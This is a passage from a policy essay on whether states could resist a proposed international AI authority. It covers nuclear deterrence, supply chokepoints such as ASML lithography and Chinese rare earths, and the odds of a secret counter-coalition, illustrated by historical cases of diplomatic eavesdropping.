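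Geist also thinks AI could improve deception as much as detection. A defender could use it to generate false signals and convincing decoys, so that collecting more data would make the attacker more confused. AI-generated deception would help a dissenting state only if its AI was good enough to fool the authority's, but a cheap physical decoy might fool the authority's AI without any AI of the state's own.

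Fearon acknowledges a gap in his argument. If AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and officers, the authority would not need to find their submarines. He considers mass mind control fanciful and adds that if it worked, nuclear weapons might not be among the world's top five problems. But persuading or compromising a few people in the chain of command might be enough to delay retaliation, and secrecy would make this hard for their government to notice.

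### How a large lead might defeat it

Hendrycks and colleagues are much less confident that deterrents would survive. They suggest that AI might make the oceans "transparent", locate mobile launchers, or enable a missile defence that eliminates retaliation. They also list a deception system of the kind Geist describes, but as a weapon that could undermine a rival's grasp of what is happening. They argue more broadly that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, so nobody can list in advance what it might produce. This is a reasonable warning about surprises, but the paper does not show that any of these systems could be built.

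In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three ways to defeat a second strike: destroying the weapons, disabling the networks that carry orders to them, and shooting down whatever is launched. They conclude that deterrence will probably hold, and that some of these methods are harder than others.

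Mobile launchers look more vulnerable than submarines. Winter-Levy said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published in March 2026 that the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and that AI is good at sorting through large amounts of data. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of noisy water that blocks radar. Even so, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, because they were loud and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet deterrent survived this tracking, so a deterrent can weaken for years without disappearing.

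Cyberattacks on command networks are the hardest route to judge. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, but the software they rely on may contain flaws that nobody has found. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect governments to protect their networks with their own AI. But members of the authority would have given up frontier AI, and might be buying their security software from the authority they wanted to keep out. They would have to rely more on older precautions, such as the sealed letter British submarines carry from the prime minister, which tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

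The most direct challenge to Fearon's view is *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, which Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation published in June 2026. Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming strikes have always been possible in principle but far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defending side goes bankrupt first. A country whose AI did most of its engineering might make interceptors for $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million. The weaker state would then spend more on each new missile than the stronger state would spend to intercept it.

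The numbers are only illustrative, but they are based on AI making interceptors a hundred times cheaper. Pimpale forecasts a roughly tenfold fall in military costs by the mid-2030s, which would make his interceptor cost about as much as the missile. His evidence comes from two rocket companies where research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Removing all of that would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Automating the rest of the work could save more, especially with good robots, but decoys would still be cheaper than interceptors. Pimpale's argument is still important because it requires only that a leader outspend its rivals by a wide margin for long enough, without any miraculous invention.

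The time needed to adapt a nuclear arsenal may matter as much as the money. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a 2025 paper on American defence, notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If the authority's research sped up sharply, its detection methods could improve several times while a rival was building one submarine. A state can deploy decoys or start moving its launchers more often within weeks, but these measures might gain it only a little time if the authority's detection kept improving.

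Other states would have warning if the authority began covering the oceans with sensors or filling space with interceptors. But a better method of analysing existing data could stay secret, as Winter-Levy observes. The United States would therefore be more dangerous with the authority's AI than rogue directors would be, because it already has the satellites, the data and the missiles. The directors would have to acquire all three or find a way to do without them.

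### If a deterrent only partly fails

Strategists disagree about how much a strike that destroyed 90% of an arsenal would change. Many academics think the remaining 10% would deter almost as well as the whole, since no government would accept the loss of several cities. American policy has long favoured limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On this view, an authority backed by American forces could make bolder threats well before it could destroy an entire arsenal. Dissenting states with small arsenals would face such threats first.

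Fear of such an attack could be dangerous even if the attack would fail. *Against racing to AGI* warns that states unsure of their deterrents may move closer to hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous warnings more seriously. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects governments with more trust in their second strike to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear systems. By that reasoning, states facing the authority would be among the most tempted to automate retaliation.

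Dissenting states might also automate nuclear retaliation in the hope of making their threats more believable. A leader whose country has already been destroyed gains nothing by destroying another, so an opponent might doubt that the leader would order retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, and *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental work by the same two researchers which found that automation may add credibility because it reduces human control. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for a similar reason. But automation also removes people who might catch a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. The authority's AI could also try to deceive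 an automatic system.

### Safe from conquest but still behind

Even if nuclear weapons always deterred the authority's backers from invading a country, they would not restore a balance of power in AI, because they cannot supply that country with frontier models, chips or researchers. North Korea's nuclear weapons have kept its government in power, but they have not made the country rich or given it much say in how other countries run the world economy.

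Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can widely subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from "strategic monopoly", in which it overturns the nuclear balance too. Much of the argument about Fearon concerns strategic monopoly. The authority could achieve subnuclear dominance even if every nuclear-armed submarine remained safe.

If an economy under the authority's control doubled every year for ten years while a dissenting nuclear state's economy did not grow, the ratio between them would increase about a thousandfold. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, the American economy is already nearly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, so a gap of that size would not by itself make it safe to invade a nuclear state. But the dissenting state would have little to offer in trade and could do little about how the authority used new resources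 elsewhere, including in space.

A state could also become dependent on the authority without ever facing a demand that it might refuse. It might first let the authority's models run its hospitals, then its ports and banks, because each step saved money. No single step would justify a nuclear war, but after ten years the government might be unable to function without the authority's permission. Hostile acts could also stay below the threshold for nuclear retaliation. As Mueller notes in the RAND collection, some attacks are too limited or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, and neither side may know in advance where the threshold lies.

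Winter-Levy replies that economic sanctions, cyber operations and propaganda have a very mixed record against nuclear-armed states. This is a fair point about coercion, where the target knows what the other side wants and can choose to endure the harm rather than comply. It is less reassuring about gradual dependence, which a government may choose for itself.

Nuclear weapons could nevertheless help a state that wanted to rebalance. If it left the treaty and restarted its AI programme, the authority's backers would have to think carefully before bombing its data centres. Soviet armies gave Stalin similar protection while he was building a bomb. The deterrent would give the state time, but to use it the state would need chips, electricity, skilled people and some defence against sabotage.

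### Promises to states without the bomb

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Of MacAskill's nine founding countries, only the United States and Britain have their own. If the United States captured the authority, Britain would be the only other founder with a deterrent, and its submarine missiles come from a stock that the United States maintains. Any counter-coalition would therefore rely heavily on France, Russia, China or another nuclear power outside the founding group.

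Such a power could promise to protect its partners, but they would have reason to doubt the promise. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. The auction comparison explains his doubt. Suppose France values avoiding nuclear war at 1,000, its own independence at 100, and Dutch independence at 10. France should then accept up to a 10% risk of nuclear war to save itself, but only a 1% risk to save the Netherlands. The authority could put pressure on the Netherlands while assuring France that French interests were safe.

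During the Cold War, the United States made its promise to defend Western Europe more believable by stationing hundreds of thousands of troops there, many of whom would have died in a Soviet attack. A coalition could try something similar, perhaps by sharing data centres and stationing the protector's soldiers beside them. But the soldiers would be of little use if the authority cut off the smaller country's access to its AI models, because a nuclear power that would not fight over losing its own access would be very unlikely to fight over a partner's.

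Trust would be weakest where partners had recently been enemies. Japan and South Korea have relied for decades on American protection against China, Russia and North Korea. If they came to fear an authority under American control, the nearest countries that could offer them nuclear protection would be those same three. They could try to build their own nuclear weapons, but this would take time, and the authority and its backers would have a strong reason to stop them before they finished.

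## Whether the authority would need its members' chips, energy and territory

A state without nuclear weapons may still control something the authority cannot do without. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Such dependence could let members refuse the authority's demands, and perhaps even shut it down.

Timing decides how much an input is worth as a weapon. If the authority starts to feel the loss after *b* years and can replace the input after *s* years, members have leverage for about

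s − b years

If members withhold an input that the authority can do without for one year but needs five years to replace, they have four years of leverage. An additional four-year stockpile would remove that leverage by lasting until the replacement is ready.

### What the authority would need, and from whom

| Input | Who controls it | When the authority would feel the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
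| Lithography machines | The Netherlands, with essential parts from Germany and the United States | After a year or so for new machines, sooner for servicing |
| Advanced chip fabrication | Mostly Taiwan | After some months, and only in new chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | Mostly South Korea, then the United States | After some months, and only in new chips |
| Refined rare earths and magnets | China | Within weeks or months, in new equipment |
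| Electricity | The host country | At once, or after a day or two on backup power |
| Data-centre sites | The host country | As soon as the host's soldiers arrive |

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. ASML (2026) reported selling 86 new ones in the second quarter of the year, including older types. If the Netherlands blocked ASML's deliveries, chip factories would keep using the machines they had. A new machine takes months to set up, and an advanced wafer then takes about three months to make, so AI developers might notice nothing for a year. Withdrawing maintenance would disrupt production sooner. About 30% of ASML's revenue that quarter came from servicing and upgrading machines already in use, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company could disable its most advanced machines remotely.

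The Dutch, German and American governments could each stop production of ASML's most advanced machines. ASML is Dutch, but the German company Zeiss supplies the mirrors and an ASML subsidiary in California makes the light sources, so none of the three governments could keep production going alone.

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the great majority of the most advanced chips, though it has made some in Arizona since late 2024. Taiwan is not among the founding members in MacAskill's proposal. It also relies on American support against China, so it would be very unlikely to join an embargo against an authority that the United States had captured.

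AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips mounted close to the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, made about four-fifths of it in 2025, and the American company Micron made nearly all the rest.

Losing the supply of new chips would slow the authority's growth in computing power but not stop it. Cloud companies expect AI chips to last five or six years. If the authority normally doubled its stock of chips every year, and better algorithms tripled what each chip could achieve, its effective computing power would grow sixfold a year, or 36-fold in two years. If an embargo stopped all deliveries and a tenth of the chips failed each year, its power would still grow by a factor of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 a year, or about sevenfold in two years. It would then have about a fifth of the computing power it would have had without the embargo.

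A power cut stops a data centre immediately unless it has backup generators, which usually have fuel for a day or two. Governments can cut the power. For example, a Texas law of 2025 requires new large data centres to have equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. The United States would be best placed to cut off the authority, as it accounted for about 45% of the electricity used by data centres worldwide in 2024, compared with about 25% for China.

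### Suppliers and hosts

An embargo on lithography machines would be slow, but it would eventually affect every data centre the authority had. If the Netherlands instead cut power to the sites on its soil, the effect would be immediate but limited to the Dutch share of the authority's computing power, perhaps 6%. The authority could move the most urgent work elsewhere. As with the kill switches, the American half would keep running even if all eight smaller founders cut the power together.

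Host states have much more leverage over directors who have gone rogue than over an authority captured by the United States, because the American government would probably help cut off the rogue directors' electricity.

A host could also seize a site and keep the chips. The model weights stored there might be encrypted, but the host could run its own models on the chips, which would give it a start on rebuilding a national programme.

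Seizing part of a chip supply chain is less useful than seizing a data centre. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which finish most of its chips, and carmakers in several countries soon ran short. The Dutch suspended their order in November, after China began allowing exports again. They had taken over the headquarters but could not make the company work without its factories in China. A data centre is easier to run alone because, once its chips are installed, it mainly needs electricity, cooling and software.

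### Weaponized interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how states gain this sort of power over one another. Businesses prefer to use whatever intermediary everyone else uses, so global networks of finance, information and production tend to centre on a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian-based service that banks use to send one another payment instructions. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

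Hubs are hard to replace because a rival has to persuade many users to switch at the same time. ASML's lithography machines are hard to replace for somewhat similar reasons. Chip factories have built their methods around these machines, and a competitor would need thousands of specialised parts from suppliers that now work for ASML.

Farrell and Newman argue, however, that a government that controls a hub also needs institutions able to use it. The United States could spy through American internet companies but lacked the legal means to make them exclude other countries. The European Union had authority over SWIFT, but its financial regulation was so fragmented that it could use that authority only when all its members agreed on sanctions. A coalition against the international authority would have the same problem as the European Union, because the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have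 their own export-control laws but no common office that could decide on a joint embargo and enforce it.

The theory has limits. Oil has so many sellers that nobody controls a point through which all of it must pass. States that fear a chokepoint may also build their own alternative, so a chokepoint may lose value each time a government uses it. When the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018, China became more determined to make its own chips.

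### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used to make very strong magnets for electric cars, missiles, wind turbines and data-centre equipment. In 2024 China mined 60% of the main rare earths used in these magnets, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's commentary *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*.

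In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere cut or paused production. China then granted enough licences for exports to recover. On 9 October it announced much wider controls covering five more elements, processing equipment, and foreign products made with Chinese rare earths or technology. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk.

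China won concessions for this within weeks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to in South Korea on 30 October. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspended port measures against Chinese shipping. It also suspended, for a year, a new rule that extended American export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its restricted lists. The law firm Wiley, in *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, says this last suspension was in return for China delaying its October controls.

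But the rule was only about a month old, and the White House list includes no change to the older limits on selling advanced chips to China. China also made concessions, including a promise to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans in each of the next three years. American tariffs were hurting Chinese exporters, so it is hard to tell how much China gained from its rare earths alone. They seem to have been enough to reverse a recent, fairly small measure, but members trying to dissolve the authority would be asking for far more.

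China has kept its leverage over rare earths. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that China extended the suspension of its October controls by two months, to 10 January 2027. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the April 2025 licensing rules remain in force. By suspending the wider October controls for short periods, China can still threaten to impose them while giving its customers less reason to pay for alternatives.

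Those alternatives are coming slowly. The IEA's 2026 outlook for critical minerals found that new refining projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia slightly reduced China's share in 2025. But even with planned expansions, existing plants outside China would meet only about a quarter of demand outside China for refined magnet rare earths in 2035, and less than a fifth of demand for magnets. Only one supplier outside China makes the equipment for an important technique for improving magnets, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. Japan adapted better than most countries after China restricted supplies in 2010. It cut its use of rare earths by 30% but did not end its dependence.

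In the formula, *b* was a matter of weeks for carmakers and *s* is probably more than ten years. The authority would be much harder to hurt, because it would need only a small share of the world's magnets and could outbid carmakers for whatever China's competitors produced. The IEA estimates that keeping a year's stock of the exposed rare-earth materials for all countries outside China together would cost about $200 million, a negligible part of the budget of a body building frontier AI.

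### How long China has needed to replace ASML

Lithography is a better test of how quickly a powerful state can escape a chokepoint, because China has been trying to do so for years. ASML has never delivered China a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which prints the finest patterns. The Dutch government withheld permission for the first one in 2019, under American pressure.

Chinese companies have since made real progress on older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) relays a report that a state-backed company in Shanghai has begun mass-producing the most advanced version, with the first deliveries due this year. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected China to make that version on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. But the first deliveries are well short of a commercial scale.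 Chinese output is about five machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

China is further behind on EUV, where its prototype machine had made no chips by August 2026. A Shanghai start-up has shown a light source with an output of 15 watts, while ASML's commercial machines use hundreds. The light source is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). If that estimate is right, China will have needed at least ten years to replace one part of an EUV machine, despite its huge resources and many engineers.

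China did this without the large lead in frontier AI that the authority would have. But Chinese engineers could study older ASML machines and hire people who had worked on them. The forecast for the older machines also shows that outsiders can badly misjudge a secretive programme. Members that relied on the Dutch chokepoint would need to know how close the authority was to making its own machines, which the authority would have good reason to hide.

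### The threats in the Intelsat plan

In a note for Forethought, MacAskill lists threats that countries could make before the authority exists, including withholding AI chips and EUV machines from the United States or supplying China instead. Countries could also buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in an international project.

The threat to withhold machines would currently cost unusually little to carry out. According to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026), ASML expects demand to exceed its planned supply in both 2027 and 2028, and Shilov's *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that customers already want to place orders for 2030. If the Netherlands refused to license a sale to one customer, ASML could sell the machine to another, while the rejected customer would have no other supplier.

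Supplying China would be much harder, because the EUV machines contain American light sources, which the United States could withhold. The threat to supply China would also work only if China were still outside the authority and free to build its own models.

Joining the authority would weaken all these threats. One reason the note gives for the United States to join is to secure its supply chain. Members would promise it a certain number of chips, give it priority for the best ones, and persuade ASML and TSMC to expand. If the Dutch government later withheld machines, it would be breaking a promise and facing an authority that had already stockpiled a very large number of chips for its training runs. The suppliers would have more bargaining power before signing than after.

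### When the supplier needs the authority too

An embargo invites retaliation. The authority could cut off the Netherlands' access to its models in seconds, while a Dutch embargo might take a year to have any effect. Suppose the Netherlands loses 1 unit a month from the first day, while the authority loses nothing for 12 months and then 5 units a month. The authority's total losses would equal the Netherlands' after 15 months, because 5 × (15 − 12) = 15. If the authority had an extra year's supply of chips in reserve, this would take 30 months.

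A government might last 15 months without frontier AI in the authority's early years, when most businesses could go back to older models. Lasting that long would be far harder once hospitals, banks and ports depended on the authority every day. ASML would probably also use the authority's models to design and repair its machines, so retaliation by the authority could damage the industry that gave the Netherlands its leverage.

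The authority would be a hub in Farrell and Newman's sense, as ASML is, but nearly every business might need its models, while only a few companies buy lithography machines. It would also have a single management, and the several governments supplying it would have to coordinate with each other.

Mutual dependence could still restrain both sides. If the Netherlands had nothing the authority needed, the authority could cut it off without hurting itself. The threat of a Dutch embargo might therefore prevent some bullying, even if the Dutch would lose more than the authority by carrying it out.

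Suppliers can also undercut one another's restrictions. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens. South Korean companies found other sources, including a Belgian plant part-owned by a Japanese firm, and expanded production at home. Their chip factories kept running, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. Both countries are among the founding members of the authority MacAskill proposes.

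An embargo on high-bandwidth memory would have the same problem. If South Korea stopped selling it to the authority, the authority would lose access to four-fifths of the world's supply, but Micron would still make the remaining fifth. The authority might be able to buy everything it needed from Micron at a high price, leaving ordinary customers short. To be effective, an embargo has to include every important supplier at some stage of production. EUV machines matter so much because they have only one supplier.

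### How the dependence could fade

Stockpiling is the easiest way for the authority to protect itself. The IEA estimates that countries outside the dominant suppliers could keep stocks of 11 high-risk minerals for less than $900 million a year in total. But the light-sensitive chemicals that coat wafers, most of which come from Japan, last only months. Lithography machines can be stored for longer, but a buyer can't easily build up a reserve while ASML is sold out. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps another 30% in 2028. Together, the two increases would raise capacity by only 69%.

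The authority might use AI to design its own supply chain. AI already helps engineers lay out chips, and Google has used it for its own AI processors since about 2020. Manufacturing is harder to speed up. Suppose that building a substitute for an EUV machine takes ten years, with seven for design and analysis and three for construction and physical tests. AI that makes the first part ten times faster reduces the total to 3.7 years, and no further speedup of that part could bring it below three. Davidson argues for Forethought that a leader could do without trade. That argument depends on how long the physical work takes, since the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could expand its chip production.

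Robots could shorten the physical part as well. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots since 2001, with some of its production lines running for weeks without supervision. Advanced chip factories also move wafers automatically. But people still install the machines, repair them and work out why a batch has failed, and both kinds of factory buy parts from many other companies. To manage without its members' workers, the authority would need robots that could do most of this work, as well as the magnets to build them.

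Having its own power plants is a more immediate option. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI brought in gas turbines to run its data centre in Memphis before the local grid could supply enough electricity. Gas turbines need a pipeline, though, and a host can close a pipeline almost as quickly as it can cut a cable. A nuclear reactor usually goes 18 to 24 months between refuellings, and solar panels with batteries need no fuel at all. Either would protect the authority from a utility company that followed government orders, but not from the host's army, unless the authority had armed guards or robots of its own.

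Putting data centres in orbit could remove the need for a host state. Satellites in a suitable orbit get almost constant sunlight, and no government could send soldiers to them. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one of Nvidia's AI chips. Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

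These plans fall far short of a frontier data centre, which can use a gigawatt of power. Sunlight in orbit carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that convert a quarter of it to electricity would have to cover about three square kilometres to supply a gigawatt. In a vacuum the chips can lose heat only by radiating it. A radiator at 20°C gives off roughly 750 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so the data centre would also need about 1.3 square kilometres of radiators. Dividing the data centre among thousands of satellites would make it easier to launch, but the satellites would have to exchange data fast enough to work as one computer.

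The authority would also need rockets and a launch site, which at present would make it depend mainly on the United States. Under international law, a state normally keeps jurisdiction over the satellites it registers, but this might protect members less than they expect, because intergovernmental organisations can register their own, as the European Space Agency does. If the authority did this, its data centres in orbit would have no host government, although several countries have weapons that could destroy them.

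Moving to orbit would increase the authority's need for chips. Technicians can replace a failed processor in Nevada, but the authority would probably have to abandon one that failed in orbit and launch another. Satellites in low orbits also last only about five years. The authority could stop depending on the countries that host its computers and still depend on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea for replacement chips. Those three countries would have a few years to use that dependence before the authority learned to make the chips itself.

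## Whether a counter-coalition could form without being detected

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would do best to agree on an embargo before the authority knew they were discussing one. In the earlier example, the authority could do without an input for one year but would need five years to replace it, which gave members four years of leverage. With a year's warning, it could stockpile another year's supply and start on the replacement a year sooner, which would cut that leverage to two years. Whether it got that warning would depend partly on what the treaty let it monitor and partly on what it could overhear without permission.

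### Chip registries and diplomatic cables

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the large clusters of AI chips are and what they are used for. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "off switch" for AI, the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and halt frontier development. Aarne and Petrie propose hardware guarantees, which would be one such means, and an international registry of chip factories, powerful chips and data centres. Inspectors from the major blocs would work inside the factories. National intelligence agencies would also look for violations and probably report them to the international body, as they do now with nuclear programmes. Small amounts of computing power might still escape the registry.

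Breaking MacAskill's limit would take a large cluster. A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, and is busy 40% of the time, does about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. Reaching 10^27 operations in that time would take about 290,000 of these chips, drawing perhaps 400 megawatts. Better chips and algorithms would shrink the cluster a state needed, though the authority could lower its limit in response.

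A member trying to catch up with the authority would be doing what the inspectors were looking for. Before 1914 Germany could count the battleships in British shipyards, but no treaty prohibited them. The Soviet bomb programme was not subject to inspection. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953. The Soviets tested a bomb that August, and the United States found out only when an aircraft picked up radioactive debris over the Pacific. A working chip registry would make a surprise on that scale much less likely.

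Relying on members' intelligence agencies to report each other would work less well if several members were colluding. Suppose that Japanese intelligence found a secret computing cluster in South Korea. If Japan had also come to fear the authority, Japan might not report it. The authority would need its own inspectors, or enough rival agencies that at least one would report what it found.

States could form an alliance without using chips to train a model. Their ministers could agree, for example, to stop selling lithography machines or to cut the power to their data centres on the same day. To detect such an agreement, the authority would have to read their messages, tap their phones or recruit their officials. It does not need these powers to enforce a training limit, so the founders could refuse to grant them. That would give some protection against directors who had gone rogue, but very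 little against an authority under American control, because the United States already has these abilities and has used them on friendly governments for at least a century.

### Washington, 1921

In November 1921 the United States hosted a conference to limit the size of the great powers' navies. A small American codebreaking bureau, the Black Chamber, had already broken Japan's diplomatic ciphers. According to the U.S. Army, the bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months.

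Before the Washington Naval Conference, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, had reason to worry that Britain and Japan, allies since 1902, would act together. In July the British foreign secretary proposed a preliminary meeting in London, which Hughes did not want. Intercepted cables from Tokyo showed that the Japanese government felt caught between Britain and the United States and had no joint plan with Britain. According to *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle 1985), the intercepts reassured Hughes that there was no coalition against him. He held out for a single conference in Washington and got it.

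During the conference, Japan asked for 70% of the American tonnage in large warships. Hughes could read the Japanese delegation's instructions, which eventually allowed it to accept 60% if Japan kept the battleship *Mutsu* and the powers agreed to limit fortifications in the Pacific. The final ratio for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy was 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, according to the US National Security Agency. Japan therefore got 60%, or 315,000 tons. Another ten percentage points would have added 52,500 tons, about one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

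It is hard to say how many of those tons were due to the Black Chamber. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) says it helped American negotiators push Japan to its minimum, but calls its work "of mixed importance", since some translations arrived after the newspapers had reported the news. Markle is more sceptical. Hughes had settled his aims before the conference and hardly changed them, and Japan badly wanted to cut naval construction, which was taking as much as a third of its budget. I think reading the cables mainly made it easier for Hughes to wait.

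### The Swiss cipher machines

Governments that know about codebreaking buy better ciphers, and for decades many of them bought from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. Miller (2020) revealed in *The intelligence coup of the century* that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged its machines to read customers' messages. More than 120 countries bought the machines, and at times messages sent on them made up about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The Germans left the operation in the early 1990s, but the CIA continued it until 2018.

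Swissinfo's *How manipulated Swiss tech shaped world politics* reports that the Americans read Egypt's diplomatic messages during the 1978 Camp David peace talks with Israel, and Algeria's while it was mediating over the American hostages in Iran. They also learned that Argentina's military rulers were abducting and murdering opponents. In 1989, they got their first clue that Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama, was hiding in the Vatican's embassy there from the Vatican's own messages.

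The results varied. Noriega surrendered after ten days. The CIA's own historians called the Egyptian messages "priceless", but Egypt also had its own strong reasons to make peace, including the return of Sinai. The killings in Argentina continued, and Iran held the hostages for 444 days even though President Carter was getting almost daily reports.

The Soviet Union and China suspected Crypto AG and never bought its machines, but Miller reports that American spies still learned a lot about both from other countries' dealings with them. Careless partners could expose a careful member of a counter-coalition in the same way. The authority might not even need a front company, because foreign ministries that used its models to translate cables and draft replies would be giving it their secrets, unless they could run the models on machines it had no access to.

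### The Security Council, 2003

The closest precedent for spying on a coalition inside an international body comes from the months before the Iraq war. The United States and Britain wanted a second Security Council resolution to support an invasion, and needed nine votes and no veto. On 31 January 2003 an NSA official sent a memo announcing a "surge" of eavesdropping on Council members. According to CBS News, which quoted the memo, the official asked for the members' voting plans, negotiating positions and "alliances/ dependencies". Katharine Gun, a translator at the British signals intelligence agency, leaked the memo.

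In mid-March, diplomats from six undecided countries (Chile, Mexico, Angola, Cameroon, Guinea and Pakistan) met at the Chilean mission to draft a compromise. Earlier drafts had reached the Americans, so the ambassadors could read the new one but not take it out of the room. The Los Angeles Times' *Speak Into My Attache Case* reports that their phones began ringing during the meeting, and that Washington was already complaining to their foreign ministers about "an unfriendly act". Mexico's ambassador, Adolfo Aguilar Zinser, gave the Associated Press a similar account in Stevenson (2004), *Mexico's Former UN Envoy Says*. He said that only the people in the room knew what the compromise said, but an American diplomat called early the next morning to reject it.

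The group's existence was public. MEED's *Debate on second Iraq resolution continues at UN* had reported that the six would meet on 14 March. Eavesdropping gave Washington the text and let it respond faster. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, cites the British ambassador's report that American pressure had helped persuade Chile to drop its own proposal. By the end of that day the six had stopped looking for a consensus.

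The United States still didn't get its resolution. The Iraq Inquiry found that by 11 March nine votes looked difficult to secure in the time left. On 17 March the sponsors gave up, and France's ambassador said that a majority would have voted against them, according to RFE/RL (2003). The invasion went ahead within days. The sponsors had not lacked information. Inglis's *Support to UN Diplomatic Efforts on Iraq* (2018), an NSA newsletter item from April 2003 that later leaked, quotes the American ambassador's only complaint about the intercepts, that he had too little time to read them all.

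Seven months later, the same eavesdropping seemed to work much better. In October the Council unanimously passed a resolution that gave the reconstruction of Iraq a UN mandate. An NSA newsletter in The Intercept's *The UN Security Council* (2018) quotes an adviser at the American mission who credited the agency's reports with "isolating the French and Germans" as the other members came to support the resolution one by one. The newsletter is not a neutral source, although the praise came from someone who used the reports. The October resolution was also much easier to support, because governments could vote for it without endorsing the invasion, which was over.

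### The odds of keeping a secret

A coalition's secret is only as safe as all its members together. If each of *n* members leaks with probability *q*, and they leak independently, the plan stays secret with probability

(1 − q)^n

| Members | Each leaks with probability 10% | Each leaks with probability 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 73% | 34% |
| 6 | 53% | 12% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |

A leak can come from an intercepted call, an official who talks or a government that sells the information. Each member of a ten-member coalition would have to keep its own risk of a leak below about 7% for the coalition to have even a 50% chance of staying secret.

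These figures favour the coalition in one respect, because they include only the states that join. Suppose the organisers have to approach fifteen governments to find ten willing ones. The five that refuse also know about the plan, and have more to gain than the members from reporting it. If each of the five has a 30% chance of leaking and each member has a 10% chance, the chance of secrecy drops from 35% to about 6%.

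The longer a counter-coalition takes to prepare, the more likely it is to be detected. If each of ten members had an independent 10% chance of revealing a rival AI project each year, and the project took three years to build, it would stay secret about 4% of the time, even without any inspectors. An embargo that three suppliers could agree on in a month would be far more likely to stay secret.

Assuming that the risks of exposure are independent can make a secret look either harder or easier to keep than it is. If all ten members used the same cipher machine, and their only risk was a 10% chance that someone had rigged it, they would keep the secret 90% of the time. If the authority had supplied the machine, it might learn the secret from their first message.

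Doubts about secrecy could also stop a coalition before anyone leaked the plan. In the earlier example of ten states, joining was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 40%. A plan that needed surprise to succeed and had a 35% chance of staying secret would fall below that threshold, even if every government was willing.

### How the authority could use a warning

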